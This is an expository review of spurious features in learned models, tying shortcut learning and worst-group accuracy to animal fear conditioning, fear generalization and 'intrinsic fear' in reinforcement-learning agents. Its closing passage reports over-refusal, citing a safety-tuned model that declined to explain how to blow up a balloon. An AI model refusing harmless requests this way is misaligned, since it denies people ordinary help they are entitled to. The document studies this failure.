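# Spurious Features in Learned Models: When They Help and When They Harm

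## What a spurious feature is, with a worked example

Machine learning produces a program from examples instead of hand-written rules. In supervised learning, the most common form, each example pairs an input (such as a photograph) with a label (the answer the program should give, such as "cow" or "camel"). Training adjusts a mathematical function, the model, until its outputs match the labels on as many examples as possible. A feature is any property of the input that the model could use, like a patch of green, the outline of a hump, or a particular word. Training favours features that predict the label, regardless of why they predict it.

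A spurious feature is a cue that correlates with the label in the training data but neither causes nor defines it. *Invariant Risk Minimization* (Arjovsky et al., 2019) gives the usual example. Most photographs of cows show green pasture and most photographs of camels show desert, so a model can reach a low error by labelling green landscapes as cows and beige landscapes as camels. That model then fails on a cow on a beach. The animal's shape is the core feature, a cue that defines or determines the label for the task as intended. The grass is a spurious feature, and it is also a shortcut if the trained model relies on it. A dataset can contain many spurious features that a given model never uses.

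How many errors the shortcut causes depends on where the next photographs come from. The training distribution is the population of cases a model learned from, and the deployment distribution is the population people use it on. Any difference between the two is a distribution shift, and data from the changed population are out-of-distribution. Cue reliability is the share of cases in a given population in which the cue points to the right label. Arjovsky and colleagues imagine one country where 80% of cow pictures show pasture and another where 90% do. Kamath, Tangella and colleagues (2021), in *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?*, contrast Ireland with India, where many more cows stand in city streets. A feature is stable, or invariant, if its relation to the label is the same in every population considered, which is nearly true of the cow's shape but not of the grass.

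Average accuracy can hide a model's reliance on a spurious feature. Suppose the background is misleading in one photograph in twenty. A model that uses only the background scores 95%, but it gets every cow on sand and every camel on grass wrong. Its worst-group accuracy, which is its accuracy on the combination of label and spurious feature where it does worst, is 0%.

Some features are anti-causal, meaning that the label causes them. A symptom is an anti-causal feature for a model that predicts the disease. Arjovsky and colleagues expect such relations to vary between populations more than relations that run from cause to label. In their smallest example, one quantity causes the target, which causes another quantity. The best linear rule for predicting the target from its cause has a coefficient of 1 everywhere, while the best coefficient on the effect changes with the amount of noise in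 the system. An anti-causal feature counts as spurious because it neither causes nor defines the label, but that does not by itself make it a bad feature to use. A doctor would ask about a cough, for example.

Labels don't have to name objects, either. For a chat model, the label may be "refuse this request", and refusing a harmless request that resembles harmful ones is called over-refusal. A reward model is trained on human preferences to score answers, and developers then use its scores to train another model. The reward model's label is "the answer people preferred", and an answer's length can be a cue to that label.

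### Rival meanings of the word

Eisenstein (2022) points out in *Informativeness and Invariance* that researchers often invoke spurious correlations without formally defining them. The informal idea is that a spurious feature is useful in the training data but unreliable in general. An older usage, which Eisenstein traces to a 1954 paper by Simon, applies a different test and counts a correlation as spurious when no direct causal relation explains it.

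Bell and Wang (2024), in *The Pragmatic Frames of Spurious Correlations in Machine Learning*, reviewed 65 papers to find out why researchers object to certain correlations. They found four grounds, which they call frames. Under relevance, a model should use only correlations that bear on the task. Under generalizability, it should use correlations that hold in unseen data. Under human-likeness, it should use the correlations a person would use for the same task. Under harmfulness, it should avoid correlations that do social or ethical damage. The papers rarely use causality, the test a statistician would apply, probably because ordinary training data seldom show what causes what.

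A cue can count as spurious by one test but not by another. The phase of the moon affects both the tides and the brightness of the night. Changing the tide would not change the light, so the correlation between them is spurious in the statistician's sense. It is also very stable, and Bell and Wang remark that a model predicting tides from night-time brightness might do reasonably well. In their toxicity example, minority groups attract a great deal of online abuse, so mentions of those groups correlate with toxic text, and the correlation persists in new data. But a filter that relies on it will flag neutral uses of "gay" or "lesbian" and censor the people it should protect. In CelebA, a collection of celebrity faces, 95% of the images of blond people show women, and models trained to recognise hair colour tend to use gender as well. Researchers treat that as spurious because gender is a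 protected attribute, though Bell and Wang doubt that it does much harm.

Human-likeness is the oddest of the four grounds for calling a correlation spurious, since developers of medical systems often want to outperform human diagnosticians, and a system may do so by using a cue no doctor has noticed. Generalizability has a more important problem, which is that no correlation holds in every conceivable population, so "does not generalize" means little until someone specifies which populations count. Bell and Wang conclude that spuriousness is in the eye of the beholder. That seems right about whether a correlation is objectionable, but too strong about the causal sense of the word, because once the task is fixed, grass is not part of what a cow is, whatever a developer expects. If "spurious" refers only to cues that neither cause nor define the label, then whether a cue is stable, human-like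 or harmful remains a separate question.

### Irrelevant features and necessary ones

These terms are hard to apply to language, because a word can be needed to determine the label without being enough to determine it. *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?* (Joshi, Pan and He, 2022) compares two cues that researchers had both called spurious. One is the director's name in a film review. A review that calls Spielberg's new film brilliant is still positive if "Spielberg" is blanked out. The other is "not" in natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither. Given a premise that some sum keeps growing, "The differential will not grow" is a contradiction. If "not" is blanked out, nobody can tell what the label should be.

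They make the difference precise with two probabilities:

- The probability of necessity takes examples that have the feature and the label, and asks how often the label would change if something else stood in the feature's place.
- The probability of sufficiency takes examples that have neither, and asks how often inserting the feature would produce the label.

The director's name scores low on both necessity and sufficiency. "Not" scores high on necessity but low on sufficiency, because its effect depends on the words around it. Joshi and colleagues define a feature's spuriousness as one minus its probability of sufficiency, and admit that on a strict reading this makes nearly every word spurious. Under the causal definition, "not" is not a spurious feature, because it helps determine the label. But part of its correlation with the label is spurious. The crowdworkers who wrote the examples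 often produced contradictions by negating the premise, so "not" predicts contradiction more strongly in the dataset than its meaning warrants.

The distinction between irrelevant and necessary cues matters most when someone tries to remove a cue. Joshi and colleagues added an irrelevant cue, a double exclamation mark, to a quarter of their examples and paired it with the "neutral" label 90% of the time. They used word overlap between the two sentences in an example as the necessary cue. High overlap usually goes with entailment, and swapping one of the shared words usually breaks the entailment, but "The doctor paid the actor" does not entail "The actor paid the doctor" even though the words are the same. They then removed each cue from the internal representations of RoBERTa-large, a 2019 language model, by repeatedly deleting the directions from which a simple classifier could detect it.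 Removing the punctuation hardly changed accuracy, but removing word overlap caused a large drop on the group they reported, the minority of examples where the cue and the label conflict.

Balancing the data gave a similar split. A model trained only on high-overlap pairs, with all labels equally common, still did badly on low-overlap pairs, even though overlap did not predict the label in its training set. The punctuation mark produced no such gap. This compares one planted cue with one natural one, so some of the difference may come from the planting, but the mechanism is plausible. A necessary word contributes meaning in combination with other words, so deleting it also removes those combinations.

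Reliance on necessary cues is also hard to test. For sentence pairs with high overlap and no entailment, RoBERTa-large scored 93.6% on pairs from the ordinary dataset but 56.2% on a purpose-built challenge set. The challenge set used constructions that were rare in training, such as passives, so the low score reflects both reliance on overlap and unfamiliarity with those constructions.

### Benign and harmful spurious features

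A spurious feature does no harm if a model never learns it. *Beyond Distribution Shift* (Murali, Puli and colleagues, 2023) therefore defines a spurious feature as harmful for a given model if it is easier to learn than the core feature, and benign if it is harder. Formally, the feature is harmful when breaking its correlation with the label would make the training task more difficult for that model. The paper measures difficulty mainly by prediction depth, which is roughly the number of layers a network needs before its prediction stops changing.

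One experiment used "dominoes", pairs of pictures stacked one above the other. The bottom picture was the core feature, and the top picture was a spurious feature that agreed perfectly with the label in training. When the bottom pictures were coats and dresses and the top ones were photographs of aeroplanes and cars, the top picture was harder to learn. The network learned the clothing and still scored 98.95% when the experimenters blanked out the top half. When the top pictures were handwritten zeros and ones, they were easier to learn than the clothing, and accuracy on the clothing alone fell to 50.75%, about what guessing would give. The same cue can also be harmful for one network and benign for another. For example, if a white square sits in the left corner of even digits and the right corner of odd ones, a network that keeps track of position uses the square, but a network whose design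 discards position cannot.

Murali and colleagues' use of "harmful" assumes that the correlation vanishes in the test data. On held-out dominoes where the top picture still matched the label, the networks with the easy cue scored slightly higher than those with the hard one. The scores were 99.95% and 99.12% for the clothing pair, and the order was the same in the other two pairs they tried. Their definition therefore identifies the cues a model is likely to use. Whether using a cue does harm depends on how reliable it is in deployment, which an example with every reliability known helps to show.

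### The coloured digits

Arjovsky and colleagues built a spurious feature into MNIST, a standard collection of greyscale handwritten digits. They gave each image a provisional label, 0 for the digits 0 to 4 and 1 for the digits 5 to 9, and then flipped that label at random in 25% of cases. The digit's shape therefore predicts the final label correctly 75% of the time in both the training and test data. They then coloured each digit red or green so that the colour matched the final label in 80% of one training set, 90% of another, and only 10% of the test set. When the two training sets are combined in equal parts, colour predicts the final label correctly 85% of the time.

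Kamath and colleagues reduce the problem to two binary cues. The two labels are equally common, and once the label is given, whether shape is right tells nothing about whether colour is right. Four things can then happen in training:

| Case | Calculation | Share of training images |
|---|---|---|
| Both cues right | 0.75 × 0.85 | 63.75% |
| Colour right, shape wrong | 0.25 × 0.85 | 21.25% |
| Shape right, colour wrong | 0.75 × 0.15 | 11.25% |
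| Both cues wrong | 0.25 × 0.15 | 3.75% |

When colour and shape agree, they give the same prediction. They disagree in 32.5% of images, and colour is right in 65% of those. The best rule is therefore to always follow colour, which gives 85% accuracy. Using shape as well doesn't improve accuracy. It only changes how much confidence a prediction deserves, which is 94% when the cues agree and 65% when they conflict.

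Suppose colour is right a fraction *q* of the time in deployment. The learned rule's accuracy is then *q*, while a rule that uses only shape is accurate 75% of the time whatever *q* is. Someone who knew *q* could do at least as well as either rule by following colour when it is reliable, ignoring it when it is weak, and inverting it when it is usually wrong.

| Colour reliability in deployment (*q*) | Learned rule (colour) | Shape alone | Best rule if *q* is known |
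|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 95% | 75% | 95% |
| 85% | 85% | 75% | 85% |
| 75% | 75% | 75% | 75% |
| 60% | 60% | 75% | 75% |
| 50% | 50% | 75% | 75% |
| 25% | 25% | 75% | 75% |
| 10% | 10% | 75% | 90% |

The break-even point is *q* = 75%, the reliability of the core feature, shape. Above it, the shortcut is more accurate than shape. Colour had to be more than 75% reliable in training for the model to learn the colour rule, but 76% and 99% lead to the same rule and the same accuracy in deployment. At *q* = 50%, colour carries no information, and the learned rule is 25 points less accurate than shape. At *q* = 10%, colour is highly informative in reverse, and inverting the rule gives 90% accuracy. Doing so requires information about the new population, which a model trained only on the old one lacks.

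The colour rule does less badly on mixed populations than the bottom row suggests. If most deployed images resemble the training set and a few come from the reversed population, the colour rule has higher average accuracy than the shape rule until the reversed images exceed about 13% of the total. But its worst-group accuracy is 0% even on the training distribution, against 75% for the shape rule, because it gets every image with a misleading colour wrong.

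Real networks score close to these figures but don't match them exactly. Arjovsky and colleagues trained a network in the ordinary way, and it scored 87.4% on its training sets and 17.1% on the test set. No rule can beat 85% over the whole training population, so the excess presumably comes from memorising individual images. A model would score 17.1% on the test set if it followed shape in roughly a tenth of the images where shape and colour conflict. On the same test set, a network given only grey images scored 73.0%. The training method they proposed, which looks for features whose relation to the label is the same across the training sets, reached 66.9%.

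Relying on colour can also increase a model's error without changing any of its decisions. Kamath and colleagues work through a variant where shape is right 90% of the time, while colour is right 80% of the time in one training set and 75% in the other. The rule that does best in training follows shape, so reversing the colour doesn't reduce its accuracy. But colour still affects its confidence, and when colour is right only 10% of the time, its squared error rises from about 0.15 to 0.28, while a rule that uses shape alone stays at 0.18. The practical version of Arjovsky and colleagues' remedy did worse than ordinary training on this variant, with an error of 0.38.

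### Graded cues

With two yes-or-no cues, one cue decides every prediction and the other has no effect. But most real cues come in degrees. A digit may be clearly a 7 or could also be a 1, and a hue may lie anywhere between red and green. A clear shape can then outweigh a doubtful colour, and even the weaker cue adds accuracy.

Suppose each cue yields a score that is normally distributed around a mean set by the label, with the same spread for both labels, and again suppose that the cues are independent given the label. If shape alone is right 75% of the time and colour alone 85%, the best weighted sum of the two scores is right 89% of the time. (The accuracy is Φ(√(*a*² + *b*²)), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, and *a* = 0.674 and *b* = 1.036 are the values at which Φ equals 75% and 85%.) Now suppose the weights stay fixed and only the colour means shift in deployment. When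 colour alone would be right 75% of the time, the combined rule is still right 82% of the time. The combined rule does better than shape alone until colour's reliability falls to about 64%, so a spurious cue can be less reliable than the core feature and still improve accuracy. When colour's reliability is 50%, the combined rule is right 64% of the time, and at 10% it is right 24% of the time, which is bad but less so than in the binary case.

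In *Spuriosity Didn't Kill the Classifier*, Eastwood and colleagues (2023) call cues "complementary" if they carry no information about each other once the label and population are known. They argue that discarding the unstable cue often reduces accuracy. On the coloured digits, their idealised predictor, which makes the best use of both cues in each test population, outperforms one that uses shape alone wherever colour is informative enough. The main difficulty is adjusting to a new population without labels from it.

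All these figures are calculated as if every error were equally harmful and the output were a finished answer. Outside a benchmark, missing a predator is worse than fleeing from a shadow, and the requirements for a cue depend on whether a score only ranks patients, decides their treatment, or trains another model. So to judge a shortcut, we need to know how reliable the cue was in training, how reliable it is where people use the model, what they use the output for, and how much each kind of error harms them.

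## Learned fear in animals, people and trained agents

A rat that repeatedly hears a tone just before an electric shock comes to fear the tone. Psychologists call this fear conditioning, a form of Pavlovian conditioning. The tone doesn't cause the shock, because the experimenter's equipment produces both. If the label is "a shock is coming", the tone is a spurious feature, and a rat that fears it has learned a shortcut. The tone is also the best information the rat has, because it is the only warning of a shock. Disconnecting the loudspeaker would remove that warning without stopping the shocks.

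Experimenters often measure fear through its effect on feeding. A hungry rat presses a lever for food at a steady rate, and it presses less when it is frightened. To test whether the rat fears a tone, experimenters divide the number of presses during the tone by the total for the tone and an equal period just before it. This suppression ratio is 0.5 if the tone made no difference and 0 if the rat stopped pressing during the tone.

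### Prediction, not pairing

Rescorla (1968), in *Probability of Shock in the Presence and Absence of CS*, tested an older view that fear depends on how often tone and shock occur together. ("CS" stands for conditioned stimulus, here the tone.) He held the number of pairings fixed and varied how often shocks came without the tone. He gave 24 rats five daily two-hour sessions, each with twelve two-minute tones. One group of eight received twelve shocks per session at random times, regardless of the tone. Since the tones filled a fifth of the session, about 2.4 of those shocks fell during a tone. A second group of eight had the same schedule, but without the shocks that fell outside the tones. The last eight received an average of 2.4 shocks per session at random times.

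Only the rats whose shocks all came during the tone learned to fear it. The tone had little effect on lever pressing in the two random groups, although one of those groups had received as many pairings of tone and shock as the rats that learned the fear.

Rescorla then divided 80 rats into ten groups and set the probability of a shock per two-minute interval at 0, 0.1, 0.2 or 0.4, separately for time with the tone and time without it. For a given probability during the tone, rats feared the tone less the more often shocks came without it. When the two probabilities were equal, rats showed little or no fear of the tone, even at 0.4. Rats that faced a 10% chance of shock during the tone and none without it feared the tone far more than rats that faced a 40% chance either way. Learning therefore depends on how much the cue changes the chance of the outcome, which psychologists call contingency.

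### Blocking

An animal can fail to learn about a cue that perfectly predicts an outcome. Kamin (1967), in *Predictability, Surprise, Attention, and Conditioning*, trained rats with a noise, a light, or both at once, always followed by a shock. He then presented the light alone and measured how much it suppressed the rats' behavior. Each group had between 8 and 20 rats.

| Training, in order | Median ratio when tested with the light |
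|---|---|
| 8 trials of light and noise together | 0.05 |
| 16 trials of noise, then 8 of light and noise together | 0.45 |
| 24 trials of noise | 0.44 |
| 8 trials of light and noise together, then 16 of noise | 0.25 |

Eight trials in which a light and a noise came on together and were followed by a shock made untrained rats fear the light almost completely. Rats that had already learned to fear the noise were no more afraid of the light after the same eight trials than rats that had never seen it paired with a shock, so the earlier training had blocked learning about the light. Noise training after the combined trials had a much smaller effect, giving a suppression ratio of 0.25, and Kamin's control groups suggested that this result came from the four days that passed before the test.

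Kamin's own data ruled out his guess that these rats were too occupied with the noise to notice the light. Among 153 rats trained on the noise, the median ratio rose from 0.02 to 0.15 on the first trial with the light added, before anything could have followed the light. The ratio rose in 106 rats and fell in 17. When he left out the shock on the compound trials, the rats began treating noise with light as safer than noise alone after a single such trial. The rats noticed the light and could learn from it, but they learned nothing from it when it predicted only what the noise already predicted.

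### The Rescorla-Wagner rule

Rescorla and Wagner (1972), in *A theory of Pavlovian conditioning*, put this into one equation:

Δ*V* = αβ(λ − Σ*V*)

*V* is the associative strength of a cue, or how strongly it predicts the outcome, and Δ*V* is the change in *V* on one trial. α is the salience of the cue, so a loud tone has a larger α than a faint one. β is a learning rate that depends on the outcome. λ is the greatest strength the outcome can support, and it is zero when the outcome doesn't occur. Σ*V* is the total strength of all the cues present on that trial. The bracketed term is a prediction error, the difference between what happened and what the cues together predicted.

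Suppose αβ is 0.2 for both noise and light, and λ is 1 when there is a shock. With the noise alone, the first trial adds 0.2 × (1 − 0) = 0.2 to the noise's strength, the second adds 0.2 × (1 − 0.2) = 0.16, and the third adds 0.128. After 16 trials the noise has a strength of 0.972, so when the light is introduced, the two share the remaining error of 0.028.

| Compound trial | Error, noise learned first | Light's strength afterwards | Error, no earlier training | Light's strength afterwards |
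|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.028 | 0.006 | 1.000 | 0.200 |
| 2 | 0.017 | 0.009 | 0.600 | 0.320 |
| 3 | 0.010 | 0.011 | 0.360 | 0.392 |
| 8 | 0.001 | 0.014 | 0.028 | 0.492 |

The rule also fits Kamin's variations on the experiment. Stopping noise training early produced a partial block. In the example, four noise trials instead of sixteen would let the light's strength reach 0.20. Extinguishing fear of the noise before the compound trials removed the block, as the rule predicts, because the error is then large again. Extinguishing it afterwards left the block in place, since the light's own strength had never risen.

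The same equation predicts the effect of contingency if the experimental box counts as a cue. Shocks without the tone strengthen the box's association with shock, and the box then blocks learning about the tone. If learning is equally fast with and without a shock, the box's strength settles on average at the probability of shock without the tone, and the combined strength of box and tone settles at the probability with it. The tone's strength is the difference, which is 0 for Rescorla's rats with a 40% chance of shock whether or not the tone was on, and 0.1 for those with a 10% chance during the tone and none without it. On this account, the first group should have feared the box. Rescorla saw no sign of that in how fast the groups pressed the lever between tones, but he had conditioned the rats in different chambers from the ones used for testing and given them two shock-free sessions before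 the test, so any fear of the box may not have carried over.

A linear model trained by gradient descent on squared error uses the same arithmetic. Each update changes the weight of every feature present in proportion to the error of the whole prediction. The update does not depend on which feature causes the outcome, so Kamin's pretrained rats would have learned just as little about the light even if it had been the real source of the shocks.

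### When a weak cue is worth fearing

The Rescorla-Wagner rule describes how strongly an animal comes to expect danger, and a separate calculation is needed for what it should do about it. Suppose an animal hears a rustle that means a predator with probability *p*. If it stays and there is a predator, it loses *L*. If it flees and there is none, it loses *C*, the cost of an interrupted meal. Staying costs *pL* on average and fleeing costs (1 − *p*)*C*, so the animal should flee when

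*p* > *C* / (*C* + *L*).

With *L* = 100 and *C* = 1, the threshold is 1/101, or about 1%.

| Chance that the rustle is a predator | Average cost of staying | Average cost of fleeing |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5.0 | 0.95 |
| 1% | 1.0 | 0.99 |
| 0.1% | 0.1 | 0.999 |

An animal is right to flee from a rustle that has a 5% chance of being a predator, even though 19 out of 20 such rustles are harmless. In the coloured-digit example, where all errors were equally bad, colour had to be right 75% of the time before it was worth following instead of shape. When some errors are much worse than others, a cue can be worth acting on at a reliability that would look absurd on a benchmark. But a rustle with a 0.1% chance of being a predator is not worth fleeing, even though the predator is just as deadly.

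Randolph Nesse, a psychiatrist who studies the evolution of emotions, calls this the smoke-detector principle. People put up with alarms set off by burnt toast because one missed fire would do far more harm. In their review *Fear Generalization and Anxiety*, Dunsmoor and Paz (2015) use the same reasoning to explain why animals respond to things that only resemble a known threat.

The principle justifies only some false alarms, and how many depends on the situation. For a starving animal, the loss from an interrupted meal might be 20 instead of 1. The threshold is then about 17%, so the animal should ignore the 5% rustle. The rustle also has to be evidence of a predator. If predators are nearby 5% of the time whether or not anything rustles, an animal that followed the formula with the original loss of 1 would flee all the time and never eat.

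The formula also covers only two actions, fleeing and staying. Suppose the animal can look up at a loss of 0.1, see for certain whether there is a predator, and still get away in time. Looking then has a lower expected loss than fleeing or staying whenever the probability of a predator is between 0.1% and 90%. Much of the case for fleeing at a rustle therefore depends on the animal having no time to check.

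Fleeing also keeps an animal from learning that its fear is mistaken. If predators leave the area, an animal that always flees will keep fleeing, because it never stays long enough to find out that they are gone. Dunsmoor and Paz describe the clinical version, in which people who avoid what they fear miss the experiences that would show them the fear is wrong.

The formula also assumes that whoever raises the alarm bears any harm it causes. That is true for a lone animal, but when a person mistakes a stranger for a threat, or a chat model refuses a harmless request, much of the harm falls on someone else. A threshold that is sensible for whoever raises the alarm may then be far too low for everyone affected.

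### How fear spreads

Animals rarely meet the same stimulus twice, so learned fear would be of little use if only the original cue triggered it. Dogs that learn to salivate at one tone also salivate at similar tones, but less as the tones become more different. A plot of response against similarity is called a generalization gradient. In a classic experiment by Guttman and Kalish, which Dunsmoor and Paz describe, pigeons trained to peck at one colour for food pecked progressively less at colours further from it on the spectrum. Pigeons can tell those colours apart, so the gradient was not just a failure to see the difference. However, fear can also make stimuli harder to tell apart. In one experiment that Dunsmoor and Paz review, people who had heard a tone paired with an unpleasant smell became worse at distinguishing it from tones close to it in pitch.

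The width of the gradient matters because a very wide one is associated with anxiety disorders. Lissek and colleagues tested this with rings of graded size, pairing a shock with a ring at one end of the range but never with the ring at the other end. They then showed the sizes in between and measured how much each ring strengthened the eyeblink that a sudden noise provokes. Healthy people responded strongly to the ring paired with the shock, somewhat to the ring closest to it in size, and little to the rest. Patients with panic disorder or generalized anxiety disorder had a much flatter gradient, responding strongly even to rings clearly different in size from the one paired with the shock.

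Attempts to confirm this have had mixed results. Dunsmoor and Paz list three studies that found no such difference, covering patients with generalized anxiety disorder and no other diagnosis, women with generalized anxiety disorder, and students with anxious personalities. *Reduced autobiographical memory specificity is associated with impaired discrimination learning* found no difference in generalization between panic patients, patients with other anxiety disorders and healthy people, though its participants learned to predict a neutral outcome instead of an unpleasant one. By contrast, *Dynamics of Fear‐Generalization Processes and Their Predictive Value*, the protocol for a long-term study of adolescents and adults, describes meta-analyses that found that people with anxiety disorders generalize modestly but consistently more.

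The largest recent data set suggests that part of the trouble is measurement. In *Psychometric Considerations in Assessing Fear Generalization as a Predictor of Anxiety*, Stegmann, Reutter and colleagues (2025) tested five common ways of reducing a person's gradient to a single number, using two samples of healthy people (1,175 and 256). None of the five was related to anxious traits. When they compared each person's scores from the two halves of the test, they found moderate agreement for people's own ratings but poor agreement for skin conductance, the sweating-related measure that many fear studies rely on. A measure this unreliable can't correlate strongly with anything else. The samples contained no patients, so the result doesn't contradict Lissek and colleagues directly, but it does undermine the hope of using an individual's gradient to predict who will become anxious. A small average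 difference between patients and others seems likely to be real, but it is probably too small and too noisily measured to be very informative about one person.

Fear also spreads between cues with related meanings. Dunsmoor, White and LaBar (2011), in *Conceptual similarity promotes generalization of higher order fear learning*, taught volunteers to associate two cues and then paired one with a shock. The volunteers showed more fear of the other cue, measured by skin conductance, when the two were conceptually similar, and the effect was larger in people with higher trait anxiety.

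In *Bidirectional cross-modal fear generalization*, Dou, Du and colleagues (2026) tested whether fear learned through one sense spreads to another. In their first experiment, 55 students heard a cow's call that was followed by a shock half the time. They then saw pictures of cows and other animals and rated how likely a shock was on a scale from 1 to 9. Another 40 students learned from a picture of a cow and were tested with sounds. Fear spread in both directions, but more strongly from sound to picture. Students with high trait anxiety expected more shocks and had stronger skin responses. The study was not preregistered and compared the two directions using different groups of people, so the asymmetry is less certain than the spread itself.

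In 2014 Dunsmoor and Murphy reported that fear learned from a typical member of a category spreads to unusual members, but hardly at all in the other direction. This suggested that fear follows the rules of ordinary reasoning about categories. Dou and colleagues note that a preregistered study published in 2026 failed to replicate the result.

*We have nothing to fear but everything*, an experiment presented at the 2021 conference of the Cognitive Science Society, tested how more varied examples affect what people learn to fear, which is close to the machine learning question of how a more varied training set affects a model. One group received shocks with pictures of bananas and another with pictures of various fruits. Neither group ever received shocks with pictures of vegetables. People tend to learn the narrowest category that fits the examples, so the second group should have learned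 to fear only fruit. When both groups then saw new fruits and vegetables without shocks, the skin responses of the banana group fell, but those of the fruit group didn't. The fruit group also responded more to vegetables than it had during training. These people seem to have learned from the variety that danger could come from anywhere.

How far learned fear spreads can also depend on the race of the person feared. In the preprint *The Spread of Fear*, 284 participants of various races learned to associate an unpleasant sound with one Black face and one White face, and then saw new faces that resembled the originals to varying degrees. Their physiological responses followed physical similarity regardless of the face's race, but when deciding whether a new face was the threatening one, they needed less resemblance if the face was Black. Participants who were generally more sensitive to threat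 made more of these mistakes. Outside the laboratory, such mistakes would harm the people misidentified.

### Extinction and renewal

If the tone keeps sounding without a shock, fear of the tone fades, a process called extinction. Exposure therapy for anxiety disorders relies on it. The Rescorla-Wagner rule treats extinction as learning in reverse. Without a shock λ is 0, so each trial removes a fraction of the cue's strength. With the values used above, a tone at 0.972 falls below 0.1 after eleven trials. The rule predicts that after enough trials, the rat will be indistinguishable from one that was never shocked.

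Experiments by Mark Bouton and colleagues showed that extinction does not erase the original fear association, since the fear can return afterwards. Rajagopal and Polk (2024) summarise the pattern in *ConFER*, a computational model of how fear returns. An animal learns to fear a cue in one place, A, and the experimenter extinguishes that fear in another place, B. The fear returns in full in A and mostly returns in a third place, C, but the animal stays calm in B. This return of fear outside the place of extinction is called renewal. Fear also returns in B if enough time passes, which is called spontaneous recovery.

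The rule does better if the place counts as one more cue. Suppose the cue and place A each end training with a strength of 0.5. During extinction in B, the cue falls to 0.25 and B falls to −0.25, which cancel out. The total is then 0.75 back in A and 0.25 in C, which is at least the right order. But if training and extinction both happen in A, the cue and A both fall to zero, and the rule predicts no fear anywhere. Animals do show fear when they are moved to a new place after such training. The rule also can't produce spontaneous recovery, because the strengths don't change between trials.

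In Rajagopal and Polk's model, two memories compete. Extinction leaves the cue linked to the shock and links the place to a separate memory of safety. In their simulations, fear acquired over 16 trials took 36 trials to extinguish in the same place, because the link between place and safety grows slowly. The model also predicts that pairing the cue with something pleasant would prevent relapse better than presenting the cue alone, which they leave for others to test.

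Chandrasekhar (2025) explains spontaneous recovery by proposing that people selectively maintain memories associated with bad outcomes, so the memory of danger outlasts the memory of safety. This is reasonable when missing a threat is a hundred times worse than a false alarm. A run of safe trials in one place is evidence about that place at that time, and an animal that lost its fear everywhere as a result might have to relearn it from a predator. But a patient who has become calm in a therapist's office may still be afraid at home.

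### Intrinsic fear in a trained agent

Some artificial learners have the opposite problem and forget danger too easily. In reinforcement learning, a program called an agent acts in an environment and learns from numerical rewards. A deep Q-network, or DQN, is an agent that uses a neural network to estimate *Q*(*s*, *a*), the total future reward expected from taking action *a* in state *s*. It trains on a store of recent experience. Once the agent has learned to avoid a disaster, examples of that disaster drop out of the store, the network's estimates drift, and the agent causes the disaster again.

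*Combating Reinforcement Learning's Sisyphean Curse with Intrinsic Fear* (Lipton, Azizzadenesheli and colleagues, 2016) describes a toy game in which the player earns more the higher it stands on a hill, but falls off and dies if it goes too far. A DQN quickly learned to stay on the hill. With further training, it fell into always moving uphill, and it kept dying periodically for as long as it trained.

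Their remedy was a second network, the fear model, trained to recognise states that come shortly before a catastrophe. Whenever the agent died, they put the last few states of that attempt into a danger store and the earlier ones into a safe store. The number of states that count as dangerous is the fear radius. The fear model trained on equal numbers from each store, and the danger store was never emptied. Its output, *F*(*s*), runs from 0 to 1, and they subtracted it from the value that the DQN learns to predict:

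*y* = *r* + γ max *Q*(*s*′, *a*′) − λ*F*(*s*′)

*r* is the reward received, *s*′ is the next state, and the maximum is over the actions *a*′ available there. γ is the discount on future rewards. It appears in the paper's ordinary target but is missing from this one as printed. λ is the fear factor, which sets the size of the penalty and is unrelated to Rescorla and Wagner's λ. When the agent dies, the target is *r* − λ.

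As a side effect, the equal sampling makes the fear model exaggerate rare dangers, much like the smoke detector. Suppose 1% of all states are dangerous, and the agent reaches a state whose appearance gives no evidence either way. The real chance of danger is 1%, but a classifier trained on half danger and half safety will estimate 50%. The model also learns to associate danger with whatever preceded a death, whether or not it contributed, just as a rat learns to fear the tone.

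On the hill, agents with intrinsic fear stopped dying within 14 runs. In Cart-Pole, where the agent balances a pole on a moving cart, the result depended on the fear radius. With a short radius, the fear model in the bad runs reacted only in the last five moves, too late to save the pole. A radius of 20 gave the agent time to correct itself. Lipton and colleagues also tried replaying past catastrophes more often, but that did no better than the ordinary DQN.

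Lipton and colleagues then tested intrinsic fear on three Atari games, counting each lost life as a catastrophe. It raised the score in all three. In Freeway, where a chicken crosses a busy road, the fearful agent learned quickly, while the ordinary one never scored within the time allowed. In Asteroids, the fearful agent also died less often. In Seaquest, an underwater shooting game, it died about as often as the ordinary agent, and they suspect it had found a way of playing in which the points gained were worth the lives lost.

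A penalty for going near danger is harmless as long as good behaviour stays away from danger. Lipton and colleagues prove that if rewards lie between 0 and 1, the fear model is accurate, and the best policy spends at most a fraction ε of its time in the danger zone, then learning with the penalty lowers average reward by at most λε. With the Atari setting of λ = 0.5 and ε = 1%, the loss is at most 0.005. With the λ = 40 that they used on the hill, it could be as much as 0.4, and once ε reaches 2.5% the bound is no longer informative. The penalty can therefore distort behaviour when the best states are close to dangerous ones. They give the example of a robot barber, whose reward for a closer shave keeps rising until the razor cuts the customer. A strong fear of getting that close would lead to safe but poor shaves. The bound describes the worst case, though, and in these experiments the penalty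 mostly helped.

Agents trained with intrinsic fear, a deep reinforcement learning method from the 2010s, had to die many times before they learned what to fear. In *Avoiding Death through Fear Intrinsic Conditioning*, Sanchez, Sahin and colleagues (2025) designed an agent that could be warned instead, as young animals learn fears from their parents. They stored a few short sequences of images that lead to death in a memory network, and penalised the agent whenever its recent views resembled one of them. In a simulated street where stepping off the pavement ends the attempt without any penalty or explanation, the agent learned to avoid stepping off. They used sequences because earlier memory-based agents stored single images and avoided anything that looked similar. A self-driving car built that way would keep away from all other vehicles, even though it needs to drive among them.

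Sanchez and colleagues also varied the threshold at which the fear response switches on. This produced a range of avoidance that they liken to generalized anxiety disorder. The comparison is loose, since it rests on how one agent moved in one simulated street, but the agent's avoidance varied when only the threshold changed and its memory of the danger stayed the same.

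## Chat models that refuse harmless requests

A language model trained only to continue text will continue a request for help with a crime as readily as any other request. Developers counter this with safety fine-tuning, which trains the model further on harmful requests paired with refusals, usually mixed with ordinary requests paired with useful answers. The resulting model often refuses harmless requests too. In *Refuse without Refusal*, Kim and Kim (2026) fine-tuned a model this way and asked it how to blow up a balloon. The model apologised, declined to explain anything that could cause harm, and recommended caution when handling balloons.

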